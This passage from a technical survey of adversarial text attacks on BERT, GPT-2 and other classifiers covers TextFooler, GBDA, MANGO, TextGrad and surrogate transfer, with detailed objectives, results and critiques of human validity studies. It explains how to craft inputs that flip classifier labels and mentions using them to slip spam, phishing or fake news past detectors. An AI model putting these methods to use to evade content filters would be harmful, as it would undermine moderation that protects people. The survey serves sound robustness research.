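|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
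| … without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| … without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| … without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

Workers also found it harder to tell TFAdjusted's altered sentences from real ones. They were correct 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler's sentences and the 50% expected from guessing.

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. In a long review, a few bad substitutions probably change the sentence vector too little to bring the similarity below 0.98.

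TextFooler's three success rates in the table exactly match those calculated from the accuracies in the original paper, so Morris and colleagues may have taken them from there. That would explain why they report a different figure for MR, 91.1%, when they compare search methods. A difference of a few points is negligible compared with a drop of more than 70 points.

The low figures, between 5% and 14% of texts, are better read as how often this particular search finds an adversarial example among the nearest word vectors than as proof that BERT resists true synonyms. A greedy search can miss adversarial examples that exist, and the genetic search did find a few more. A threshold chosen so that the average swap is acceptable also rejects good swaps that happen to score low.

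### What the filters miss

Chiang and Lee tested the filters directly on AG News. Word-vector similarity scored 0.98 at telling right-sense synonyms from antonyms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.63 at telling them from synonyms in the wrong sense. At telling them from other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, worse than chance, because the vectors place "recommends" closer to "recommend" than they place a real synonym.

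The sentence-similarity constraint did no better. Replacing between one and ten words per text with antonyms lowered the USE similarity to the original about as much as replacing them with synonyms, and even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or above. Attacks typically set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower, so the filter can let through a text whose meaning has been reversed.

These results also qualify TFAdjusted's record of no grammatical errors. A high word threshold favours replacing a word with another form of itself. In the first example that Morris and colleagues print, changing "film" to "films" flips "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative to positive. That swap is harmless, but a wrong verb form is a grammatical error that LanguageTool often misses. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences that LanguageTool had passed as correct and put an average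 of 4.37 verbs in each into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

PWWS hardly filters its substitutes and ignores word senses. Of 26,600 words that it replaced in attacks on BERT, 20% got a synonym in the right sense and 75% got a synonym in some other sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

### Are 96% of successful attacks invalid?

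Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) gave the harshest assessment of the attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran four attacks on BERT and had crowd workers judge single substitutions instead of whole texts. For each attack, workers saw 100 substitutions, each with the changed word highlighted in an 11-word passage, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning (5 means "somewhat agree").

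| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated 5 or more | Attack success, AG News | Attack success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 14.3% | 31.5% |

BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks (a USE cosine of 0.936) but still got the lowest ratings, probably because it masks the original word in BERT's input.

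To get from single words to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every one of its substitutions is. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

P(valid) = Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Averaging over the number of words the attacks actually changed gives an estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. The claim that 96% to 99% of the successes are invalid comes from these estimates.

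The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even when each would be acceptable alone. But the assumption could also make the estimate too low, because some texts are full of words with good synonyms and others are not. If q were 0.48 for half the texts and zero for the other half, the average would still be 0.24, but a two-word attack would be valid 11.5% of the time, twice what the formula gives. The true figure could therefore be several times 4%, which would still be low.

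A single clumsy substitution makes the whole attack count as invalid, even if nobody could mistake the review for a positive one. The estimate therefore tests the claim that these attacks preserve meaning, but it doesn't give the share of cases in which the classifier was right about the altered text.

Hauser and colleagues also measured how much TextFooler gains from letting a text drift from the original one step at a time. Switching off the sentence filter raised the success rate only slightly, from 85.0% to 88.8% on AG News and from 90.5% to 91.4% on Yelp. Keeping the same threshold but comparing every version with the original lowered the rate to 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp. So a large part of TextFooler's success in these tests depended on texts drifting further from the original than its stated threshold allows.

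Word frequency may also help explain why the attacks work. The words that TextFooler replaced in AG News occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements occurred a median of 18 times. On Yelp the medians were 4,240 and 19. TextFooler thus tends to choose words that are rare in the classifier's fine-tuning data. BERT-Attack's replacements were far more common, with a median of 344 on AG News, perhaps because its weak constraints give it a wider choice of damaging words.

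### The survey of 378 readers

Most of the human studies behind these attacks had very few participants. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) report in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that there were two for TextFooler, three each for BERT-Attack and BAE, and five for CLARE. In their own survey, 378 participants judged more than 3,000 texts, including originals and versions altered by nine attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, MR and Yelp. The attacks targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and no text was longer than 50 words.

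Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time. They labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). In the table, FGA and IGA are two later versions of the genetic search.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
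|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Word vectors | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | Word vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Word vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
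| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All attacks | | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that readers mislabelled 28% of the altered texts. Readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

The results behind this average differed sharply by source of substitutes. For the four attacks that use word vectors, readers did about as well as on the originals, and the differences were not statistically significant. For BAE and CLARE they did little better than chance, as expected, since a masked language model can propose antonyms. Masked language models were supposed to make attacks more natural, and these attacks did raise slightly less suspicion in two cases out of three, but often because the altered sentence was fluent and expressed a different opinion.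 HowNet, the search space in which Yoo and colleagues found success rates above 90%, also did badly here.

The survey largely supports the original claim that readers still classify TextFooler's texts correctly, and undermines the claim that the texts keep their meaning. Readers saw the right sentiment in 86% of the texts, not far below the 92% that Jin and colleagues reported, but they rated the preservation of meaning at 2.47, about midway between "somehow" and "almost". A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably hostile, so Hauser and colleagues can call nearly all of TextFooler's successes invalid even though readers label most of its texts correctly. A sentiment classifier that mislabels such a text has still made an error. Low meaning scores are much more damaging for textual entailment, where a small change of meaning can change the correct answer, but the survey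 did not cover that task.

Readers suspected tampering in 60% of the altered texts, and they picked out 52% of the changed words when told how many there were. The figure for TextFooler was 61.5%, close to the 57% that Morris and colleagues had found. Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 26% of those they found very clear, hardly more than the rate for real texts.

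Dyrmishi and colleagues spread the texts evenly over levels of alteration up to 40% of the words, or 20% for FGA and IGA, so participants saw more heavily altered texts than some attacks usually produce. This probably raised suspicion, which grew with the number of changes, but they found no effect of the number of changes on whether readers chose the right label. Each participant gave only five labels and the study covered nine attacks, so each attack got only about 210 labels. That is too few to rank the top four attacks, but the gap between them and CLARE is far too large to be chance.

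The survey's findings on grammar are odd. Readers reportedly found more errors in texts they took for human writing, and fewer in texts with more changes. BERT-Attack had the fewest errors when readers saw its texts alone but the most when they saw them beside the originals, and CLARE had the reverse. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, these oddities would disappear, and bad grammar would make readers more suspicious, as one would expect. That seems more likely than the paper's explanation that people and grammar checkers detect errors differently.

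### Does an attacker need natural text?

All these studies assume that a good adversarial example should read well. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) states the standard view that a practical attack must be imperceptible and preserve grammar and meaning, and that texts with obvious errors are acceptable only for making a model more robust.

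In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) disagree. They argue that research on attacks has mixed up several purposes, such as security, evaluation and data augmentation, and that security work should start from what real attackers want. A spammer, for example, needs a message to get through the filter and be understood, but does not need it to look unaltered. The researchers released Advbench, a collection of datasets for security tasks, and a simple attack based on hand-written rules. They report that the attack has more practical value than earlier methods.

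Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that spam, phishing, hate speech and fake news are all written for human readers. If an attack changes a politician's name to "Donald Hobo", the fake news story may get past the detector, but it won't convince anyone. Phishing depends on the reader's trust, so awkward wording can make it fail.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because each is right about a different kind of attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the use. An abusive comment can be full of strange words and still hurt its target. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share a pirated document and know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, but don't mind as long as they can read it. All of these attackers still need to preserve the content, since a threat that no longer reads as a threat has failed even if it gets past the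 classifier.

On that test, whether readers label a text correctly matters more than whether they find it suspicious, and the word-vector attacks look considerably more dangerous than BAE or CLARE. However, almost all the evidence comes from film and restaurant reviews, where dozens of words express the same general opinion. A phishing message may depend on a single link, name or instruction, and readers' judgments of reviews are weak evidence of whether that detail would survive an attack.

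## Optimising a distribution over texts: GBDA and its successors, 2021 to 2023

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the genetic search all test complete texts and keep the changes that help. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use the target model's gradients to adjust every position of a text at once. Their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) is white-box, so it needs the model's parameters, which TextFooler's attacker can't see. Comparing it with TextFooler gives an idea of how much an attacker loses by having only scores.

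GBDA uses gradients to optimise the probability of each token at each position, which works because probabilities can change gradually. It then draws texts from those probabilities. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already taken a probabilistic approach to attacking convolutional networks and an LSTM, but GBDA was built for transformers.

### A table of probabilities

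The attack stores its distribution in a matrix Θ, with one row for each token position and one column for each entry in the vocabulary. Softmax turns row i into probabilities:

πᵢ = softmax(Θᵢ)

To produce a text, the attack draws one token per position from these probabilities, independently of the other positions.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the matrix for a text of 43 tokens has 43 × 50,257 = 2,161,051 parameters.

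At the start, every entry is zero except the one for the original token, which Guo and colleagues set to 12 or 15. The original token's probability is then

e¹² / (e¹² + 50,256) ≈ 0.76 or e¹⁵ / (e¹⁵ + 50,256) ≈ 0.98

A 43-token text sampled before any optimisation would differ from the original in about ten tokens with the lower value and fewer than one with the higher. The higher value starts the search closer to the original text but makes it harder to move away from it. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which uses a similar representation for analysis rather than attack, notes that softmax barely responds to small changes when one token has nearly all the probability.

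### Feeding the classifier a mixture of tokens

GBDA replaces each token's input vector with an average over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability:

e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ (πᵢ)ⱼ e(j)

Here e(j) is the vector of token j. If "film" has probability 0.7 and "movie" has 0.3, the classifier receives 70% of one vector plus 30% of the other. A small change in Θ now causes a small change in the classifier's output, so the attacker can compute a gradient.

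The trouble is that a classifier might mislabel a blend of "film" and "movie" but get both real words right. GBDA therefore adds random noise that pushes each sample towards a single token. This is the Gumbel-softmax:

(π̃ᵢ)ⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ) / T)

The g values are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, and T is the temperature. Here is one draw for a vocabulary of three tokens, with invented numbers.

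| Token | Θ | Probability | Noise g | Θ + g | Sample at T = 1 | Sample at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| movie | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pencil | 0.0 | 0.09 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In this draw, the noise has put "movie" ahead. Over many draws, each token ranks first at a rate equal to its probability, so "movie" would rank first 24% of the time. At T = 0.1 the sample is almost purely "movie", while at T = 1 it is still a blend. A higher temperature makes the objective smoother and easier to optimise, but it also makes the samples less like real text.

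### The objective

GBDA looks for the Θ that minimises the average, over such samples, of

ℓ(π̃) + λ_lm × NLL(π̃) + λ_sim × (1 − R(x, π̃))

The first term is the margin loss, which measures how far the classifier is from making a confident mistake. If z_y is the logit of the correct label y, then

ℓ = max(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k + κ, 0)

The loss reaches zero only when some wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's by at least κ. Guo and colleagues tried κ values of 3, 5 and 10. With two labels and κ = 5, the loss reaches zero only when the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least 0.993.

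The second term penalises text that reads badly. A causal language model, which predicts each token from those before it, assigns log-probabilities to the tokens at every position:

NLL(π̃) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ (π̃ᵢ)ⱼ log p(j | π̃₁ … π̃ᵢ₋₁)

This is high when the sample puts weight on tokens that the language model finds unlikely.

The third term penalises changes of meaning, using BERTScore:

R(x, x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ)

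BERTScore matches each original token's contextual vector vᵢ with the most similar vector v′ⱼ in the altered text, and gives rarer words more weight wᵢ. The vectors come from the causal language model, so BERTScore doesn't need BERT here.

Guo and colleagues minimise the objective with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.3. They run 100 iterations with ten samples each, set λ_lm to 1, and choose λ_sim between 20 and 200 using held-out data. The attack then draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the first that fools the classifier. Some draws will fail, because the optimisation used only mixtures, not real texts. But even if one text in 20 fools the classifier, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

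### Results against GPT-2, XLM and BERT

Guo and colleagues attacked BERT, GPT-2 and an English-German version of XLM, a multilingual transformer, using 1,000 test texts per dataset. DBPedia is a dataset of encyclopedia entries sorted by subject. The table shows each classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, with the USE similarity in brackets.

| Classifier | DBPedia | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
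|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.2% → 5.2% (0.91) | 94.8% → 6.6% (0.90) | 97.8% → 2.9% (0.94) | 93.8% → 7.6% (0.98) |
| XLM | 99.1% → 7.6% (0.80) | 94.4% → 5.4% (0.87) | 96.3% → 3.4% (0.93) | 87.6% → 0.1% (0.97) |
| BERT | 99.2% → 7.1% (0.80) | 95.1% → 2.5% (0.82) | 97.3% → 4.7% (0.92) | 93.0% → 3.0% (0.92) |

Each test on MNLI has two reported figures, apparently one for changing the hypothesis and one for changing the premise. The figures range from 1.3% to 13.5%.

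GBDA left BERT's accuracy about eight points lower than BERT-Attack did on AG News and IMDB, and almost the same on Yelp. GBDA's texts had higher similarity scores on all three datasets. However, the classifiers weren't identical. The GBDA results also don't include the share of words changed, so it's unclear whether GBDA made more changes.

### What the fluency term changes

Guo and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-2 with and without the fluency term. One AG News item reports that the European Commission is about to approve "accession talks with Turkey". GPT-2 labelled it "world" with 99% confidence, and both versions of the attack changed the label to "business".

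| | Without the fluency term | With the fluency term |
|---|---|---|
| "closer to Brussels" | "closer to Uber" | unchanged |
| "The European Commission" | "Thecom Commission" | "The eurozone Union" |
| "accession talks with Turkey" | "accessrage negotiations with Turkey" | "accession talks with Barcelona" |
| Confidence in "business" | 77% | 100% |

Without the term, the attack joins word fragments that don't belong together. Adding it produces real words and correct grammar, but in one example the item is now about Barcelona negotiating to join something. In another, the fluent version changes "personal computers" to "personal consumers", which turns the item into a prediction that the number of consumers will double.

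The examples for MNLI include a more serious error. In the premise, pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits "where available", and in the hypothesis, there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the prediction went from contradiction to entailment. The swap reverses the hypothesis, and the new prediction is arguably right, but Guo and colleagues cite it as evidence that the attack makes small changes and respects parts of speech. TextFooler would not have replaced "no", because the word is on its stop-word list.

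### Limits of GBDA

GBDA can only replace tokens, because Θ has a fixed number of rows and the altered text must have as many tokens as the original. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may make the altered text less natural. They also call the distribution highly over-parameterised, since most adversarial examples need only a few changed tokens.

Drawing each position independently can also produce mismatched phrases. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" were equally good replacements and each token had a probability of 0.5, half the draws would be "New Angeles" or "Los York". To avoid these, the attack has to concentrate probability on one of the two names, which weakens the advantage of using a distribution.

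Another problem is that the classifier's tokeniser may split GBDA's output text into different tokens from those GBDA chose. For example, GBDA may produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokeniser splits that word into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens change, or roughly one in a 43-token text. Guo and colleagues computed their accuracies after retokenising the altered texts, and found that the texts still fooled the classifier.

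The attack takes about 20 seconds per text because every iteration requires a forward and backward pass through the target model, the language model and the similarity model. The language model must also share the target model's vocabulary, so Guo and colleagues had to train one for BERT. Hou, Jia and colleagues (*TextGrad*, 2022) could not run the released code against RoBERTa or ALBERT because it came with no matching language model.

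### The block-sparse attack

In *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022) objected mainly to the size of the matrix. They drop the probabilities and instead add a perturbation rᵢ to the vector of the token at each position i. With vectors of 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2, a 43-token text needs about 33,000 numbers instead of 2.2 million.

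The attack minimises

−(classifier's error) + α Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖

where ‖rᵢ‖ is the length of the perturbation at position i. Adding up plain lengths, as opposed to squared ones, favours a few large changes over many small ones. Most tokens therefore stay as they were. This is the "block-sparse" part of the name: each position is a block, and most blocks are zero.

After every gradient step, the attack replaces each vector with the token vector closest to it in angle and checks whether the resulting text fools the classifier. If the text is new, the search continues from there. If the attack has already produced that text, it continues from the unrounded vectors, so that several small steps can add up to a change of token. The attack starts with a high α and lowers it only after failing. Because it tests real tokens throughout, its success doesn't depend on chance in a final sampling step.

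| GPT-2's accuracy after the attack (USE similarity) | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 6.6% (0.90) | 2.9% (0.94) |
| Block-sparse attack | 0.4% (0.87) | 1.8% (0.87) |

The new attack fooled GPT-2 more often than GBDA did, but its altered texts were somewhat less similar to the originals. The GBDA figures are identical to those in GBDA's own paper, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the attack again.

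The block-sparse attack's reported results on MNLI are mixed. It reduced accuracy to 3.0% when attacking premises and 1.3% when attacking hypotheses, compared with 2.8% and 11.0% for GBDA. GBDA's two figures were probably swapped, because hypotheses were the easier target both for the block-sparse attack and for GBDA when another group ran it in 2023. If so, the block-sparse attack beat GBDA on both.

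Its examples show the same weakness as GBDA's. Changing "0 for food quality" to "1 for food quality" made the classifier label a hostile Yelp review positive, which is a real error. But in an entailment example, the attack changed "Most rock concerts take place" at an amphitheatre to "Many". According to the premise, the place stages rock concerts, which supports "many" much better than "most", so GPT-2's change from neutral to entailment was justifiable.

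### MANGO

Converting mixtures into real tokens can undo much of the optimisation. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023) call this conversion quantisation. In *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, they measured its effect with a "naive" attack that uses GBDA's loss without the Gumbel noise. The naive attack's loss fell lower than GBDA's during optimisation but rose sharply when the attack converted all the tokens at once. GBDA's loss rose much less, which supports using the noise.

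Their own attack, MANGO, also does without the noise, but converts one position at a time and lets the others adjust:

1. Optimise the probabilities at every position that is still a mixture.
2. Pick the position with the highest entropy, meaning the one where the probability is spread most evenly.
3. Select up to five candidate tokens there, using their probabilities and the direction of the gradient.
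4. Test each candidate as a real token, and fix the one with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat until no mixtures remain, halving the number of optimisation steps each time.

MANGO converts the most uncertain position first because conversion is likely to do the most damage there, and it is better done early, while many other positions can still compensate.

Gaiński and Bałazy tested the attacks on BERT with 1,000 training texts per task. The last column gives the best result among TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE, all run with a loose USE threshold of 0.2.

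| BERT's accuracy | Before | Naive | GBDA | MANGO | Best black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 99.6% | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 12.6% |
| IMDB | 98.2% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Yelp | 99.9% | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.9% |
| MNLI, premise | 94.7% | 31.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 94.7% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

MANGO beat GBDA on every task except Yelp, and its texts had higher USE similarity on all five, averaging 0.78 on AG News compared with GBDA's 0.72. Part of the gap may come from the settings. Gaiński and Bałazy appear to have started both attacks with a value of 10 for the original token, lower than the 12 or 15 in GBDA's paper. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, a value of 10 gives the original token a probability of 0.42, so most tokens in GBDA's first samples would have been random.

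The last column casts some doubt on the claim that gradients make an attack much stronger. With loose constraints, attacks that used only scores did slightly better than MANGO on IMDB and clearly better on Yelp. However, they stopped closer to the decision boundary. BERT still gave the correct IMDB label an average probability of 29% after BAE, compared with 0.7% after MANGO.

MANGO can't insert or delete tokens either, which was GBDA's other main restriction. It also slows down on long texts because it has to fix every position in turn. It used an average of 496 queries on AG News but 1,647 on IMDB.

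Gaiński and Bałazy also tried to run MANGO without gradients. Gray MANGO adds random noise to Θ and estimates the gradient from the resulting change in loss. It cut accuracy on AG News to 9.7%, but USE similarity fell to 0.57 and perplexity rose by about 16,000% on average. It also needs a classifier that accepts probabilities as input, whereas an ordinary online service accepts only text.

### Learning where to make changes

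TextGrad shrinks the problem in another way, by taking only 50 candidates per position from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does. It learns the probability of changing each position and the probability of using each candidate there, so a 43-token text needs 43 + 43 × 50 = 2,193 probabilities. After each gradient step, the attack adjusts the position-change probabilities so that they add up to no more than a quarter of the number of words. This limits the average number of changes across sampled texts, not the number in each one.

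At each of 20 steps, Hou and colleagues estimate the gradient from 20 texts made of real tokens. They then draw 20 more texts and keep the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If all 20 fail, the attack starts again, up to ten times.

They compared it with GBDA and with a greedy search over the same candidates. These are the success rates against BERT, with perplexity in brackets. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question.

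| Dataset | Greedy, same candidates | GBDA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.8% (428) | 85.7% (314) | 93.5% (266) |
| MNLI | 88.2% (263) | 93.4% (290) | 94.1% (193) |
| AG News | 60.4% (524) | 70.3% (457) | 74.5% (303) |
| QNLI | 68.0% (444) | 63.5% (1,473) | 70.5% (298) |

With the same candidates, optimising with gradients and restarts added between 2.5 and 14 points over greedy search, as the greedy column shows. Attackers have gained much more by loosening their constraints.

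GBDA was also slower, taking 11.4 seconds per text on SST-2, compared with 3.7 for TextGrad, 1.7 for BERT-Attack and 1.0 for TextFooler. Guo and colleagues had considered it about as fast as BERT-Attack.

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, kept GBDA's combination of learned probabilities and Gumbel-softmax but replaced its penalties for lost fluency and changed meaning with a penalty on the number of changes. The penalty applies when −Σᵢ log π(xᵢ) exceeds a set limit, where π(xᵢ) is the probability of keeping the original item at position i. This sum is low when a sample is likely to leave the whole text unchanged. The attack then draws 100 samples and counts only those within the permitted number of changes.

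With four changes allowed, the method fooled a character-level network on 84.7% of AG News items in about 18 seconds. A greedy search succeeded on 74.5% in 16 seconds, and a far more exhaustive search succeeded on 83.1% in over five hours. Xu and colleagues did not test a transformer in these comparisons, so the result supports the method in general more than its use against BERT.

### Penalties instead of pass-or-fail filters

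GBDA has no similarity threshold like TextFooler's. It sets a price on lost similarity and accepts any change that is worth it.

Suppose the correct label's logit leads by 2 and κ is 5, so the margin loss is 7. One replacement would bring the loss to zero but lower BERTScore by 0.05. With λ_sim at 20, the similarity penalty rises by 1 and the attack gains 6 overall. With λ_sim at 200, the penalty rises by 10 and the attack is better off leaving the word alone. (The fluency term is left out here for simplicity.)

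Gaiński and Bałazy give a good argument for optimising over whole texts. A filter may forbid an antonym even where other changes restore the meaning. For example, "never dull" and "always lively" mean much the same, but an attack that changes one word at a time has to pass through "always dull" or "never lively", which reverse the meaning. GBDA can change both words together.

The drawback is that the success rate depends on the penalty weight, which someone has to choose. Four groups have run GBDA against BERT on AG News. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022), from one of these groups, tested a defence that trains classifiers to be less confident, which lowered the attack's success rate to 68.9%. The table gives the results without that defence.

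| Test of GBDA on AG News | Weight on similarity (λ_sim) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | chosen between 20 and 200 | 97.4% |
| *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* | not given | 98.6% |
| Gaiński and Bałazy | 20 | 87.0% |
| Hou and colleagues | 200 | 70.3% |

Hou and colleagues chose a weight of 200 because lower weights produced very poor texts. The classifiers and test texts also differed, so the spread isn't due to the weight alone. Still, a 28-point range for one attack on one dataset makes any single figure hard to rely on.

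Comparing GBDA with TextFooler is harder still. Gaiński and Bałazy note that TextFooler stops at the first flipped label while GBDA continues towards a confident error, and that this difference favours TextFooler on similarity scores. They conclude that accuracy under attack is the fairest measure. However, that measure doesn't account for how much each attack was allowed to change the text.

An attacker can combine the two approaches. Guo and colleagues mention filtering the texts drawn at the end as an option, but they checked only that the classifier got them wrong. Later attacks reintroduced limits. In the block-sparse attack, a text counts as a failure if its similarity is too low, and Xu and colleagues discard samples with too many changes.

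Four examples suggest that a similarity filter might not have helped much. Gaiński and Bałazy picked them at random from texts where BAE, GBDA and MANGO had all succeeded with a USE similarity above 0.9. In one, Brazil's congress approves an overhaul of bankruptcy laws. GBDA changed "bankruptcy laws" to "privacy laws", while MANGO changed it to "elections laws" and the headline to "brazil passes golf reform". BERT's label changed from "business" to "world", which is sensible for a story about election law. In another, MANGO changed the hypothesis "there is no embroidery in the houses" to "there is no erosion in the ruins". BERT's new label, "neutral", was correct because the premise describes houses full of embroidery and mentions neither erosion nor ruins.

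## Carrying attacks from one model to another, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who can't see inside the target model can run GBDA, TextFooler or any other attack on a model of their own, called the surrogate, and submit the results to the target. The attacker can either finish an adversarial text on the surrogate and reuse it unchanged, or learn a distribution over texts on the surrogate, as GBDA does, and draw new texts until the target misclassifies one. Reused texts usually fail. Repeated drawing has succeeded on more than 90% of texts, but it allows the attacker up to 1,000 attempts at each one.

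### Reusing finished texts

Jin and colleagues collected altered texts that had fooled one model and gave them to two others.

| Dataset | Texts made against | Accuracy of the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | WordLSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN 84.1%, WordLSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
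| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

These models classify about 90% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, so most of the reviews altered to fool one model did little to lower another's accuracy. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews altered to fool WordCNN, compared with 90.9% of unaltered reviews. The attacks probably transfer poorly because TextFooler often stops just after the target model's label flips.

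Attacks transferred between models more successfully on SNLI, perhaps partly because some of the altered hypotheses had a new correct label, so any good model should change its prediction.

Jin and colleagues also conclude that texts made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best, but their figures don't support this. Texts made against WordLSTM lowered WordCNN's accuracy more than texts made against BERT did. On SNLI, texts made against ESIM also lowered InferSent's accuracy more than those made against BERT.

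Li, Ma and colleagues got similar results with BERT-Attack. Texts made to attack one model left other models 71% to 87% accurate on IMDB and 43% to 60% accurate on MNLI. The direction of transfer mattered in one case, where IMDB reviews made against the larger version of BERT left the smaller one 71% accurate, while those made against the smaller version left the larger one 86% accurate.

*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) is later and much weaker evidence. It bases its claim of transfer across architectures on three altered sentences. All three fooled BERT and another transformer, ELECTRA, but none fooled DistilBERT, and ELECTRA's confidence in the wrong label never rose above 52.7%.

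### Which surrogate to use

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested transfer among 63 models, including convolutional networks, LSTMs, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The models differed in depth, word vectors and how they split text. The researchers attacked each model with PWWS and with the genetic search, then tested 500 of the successful adversarial texts on the other models.

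Some models are easier to fool than others, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. To account for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each model twice from different random starting points and measured how often texts made against one copy fooled the other. Suppose texts made against one copy of an LSTM fool the other copy 45% of the time, and texts made against a convolutional network fool that same LSTM 35% of the time. The difference in architecture then lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. The table gives the average reduction for each kind of difference.

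| Difference between surrogate and target | PWWS, AG News | PWWS, MR | Genetic, AG News | Genetic, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation (words, pieces or characters) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation mattered most and depth least in all four columns. But the choice of surrogate made little difference with the genetic search, where every drop was below five points.

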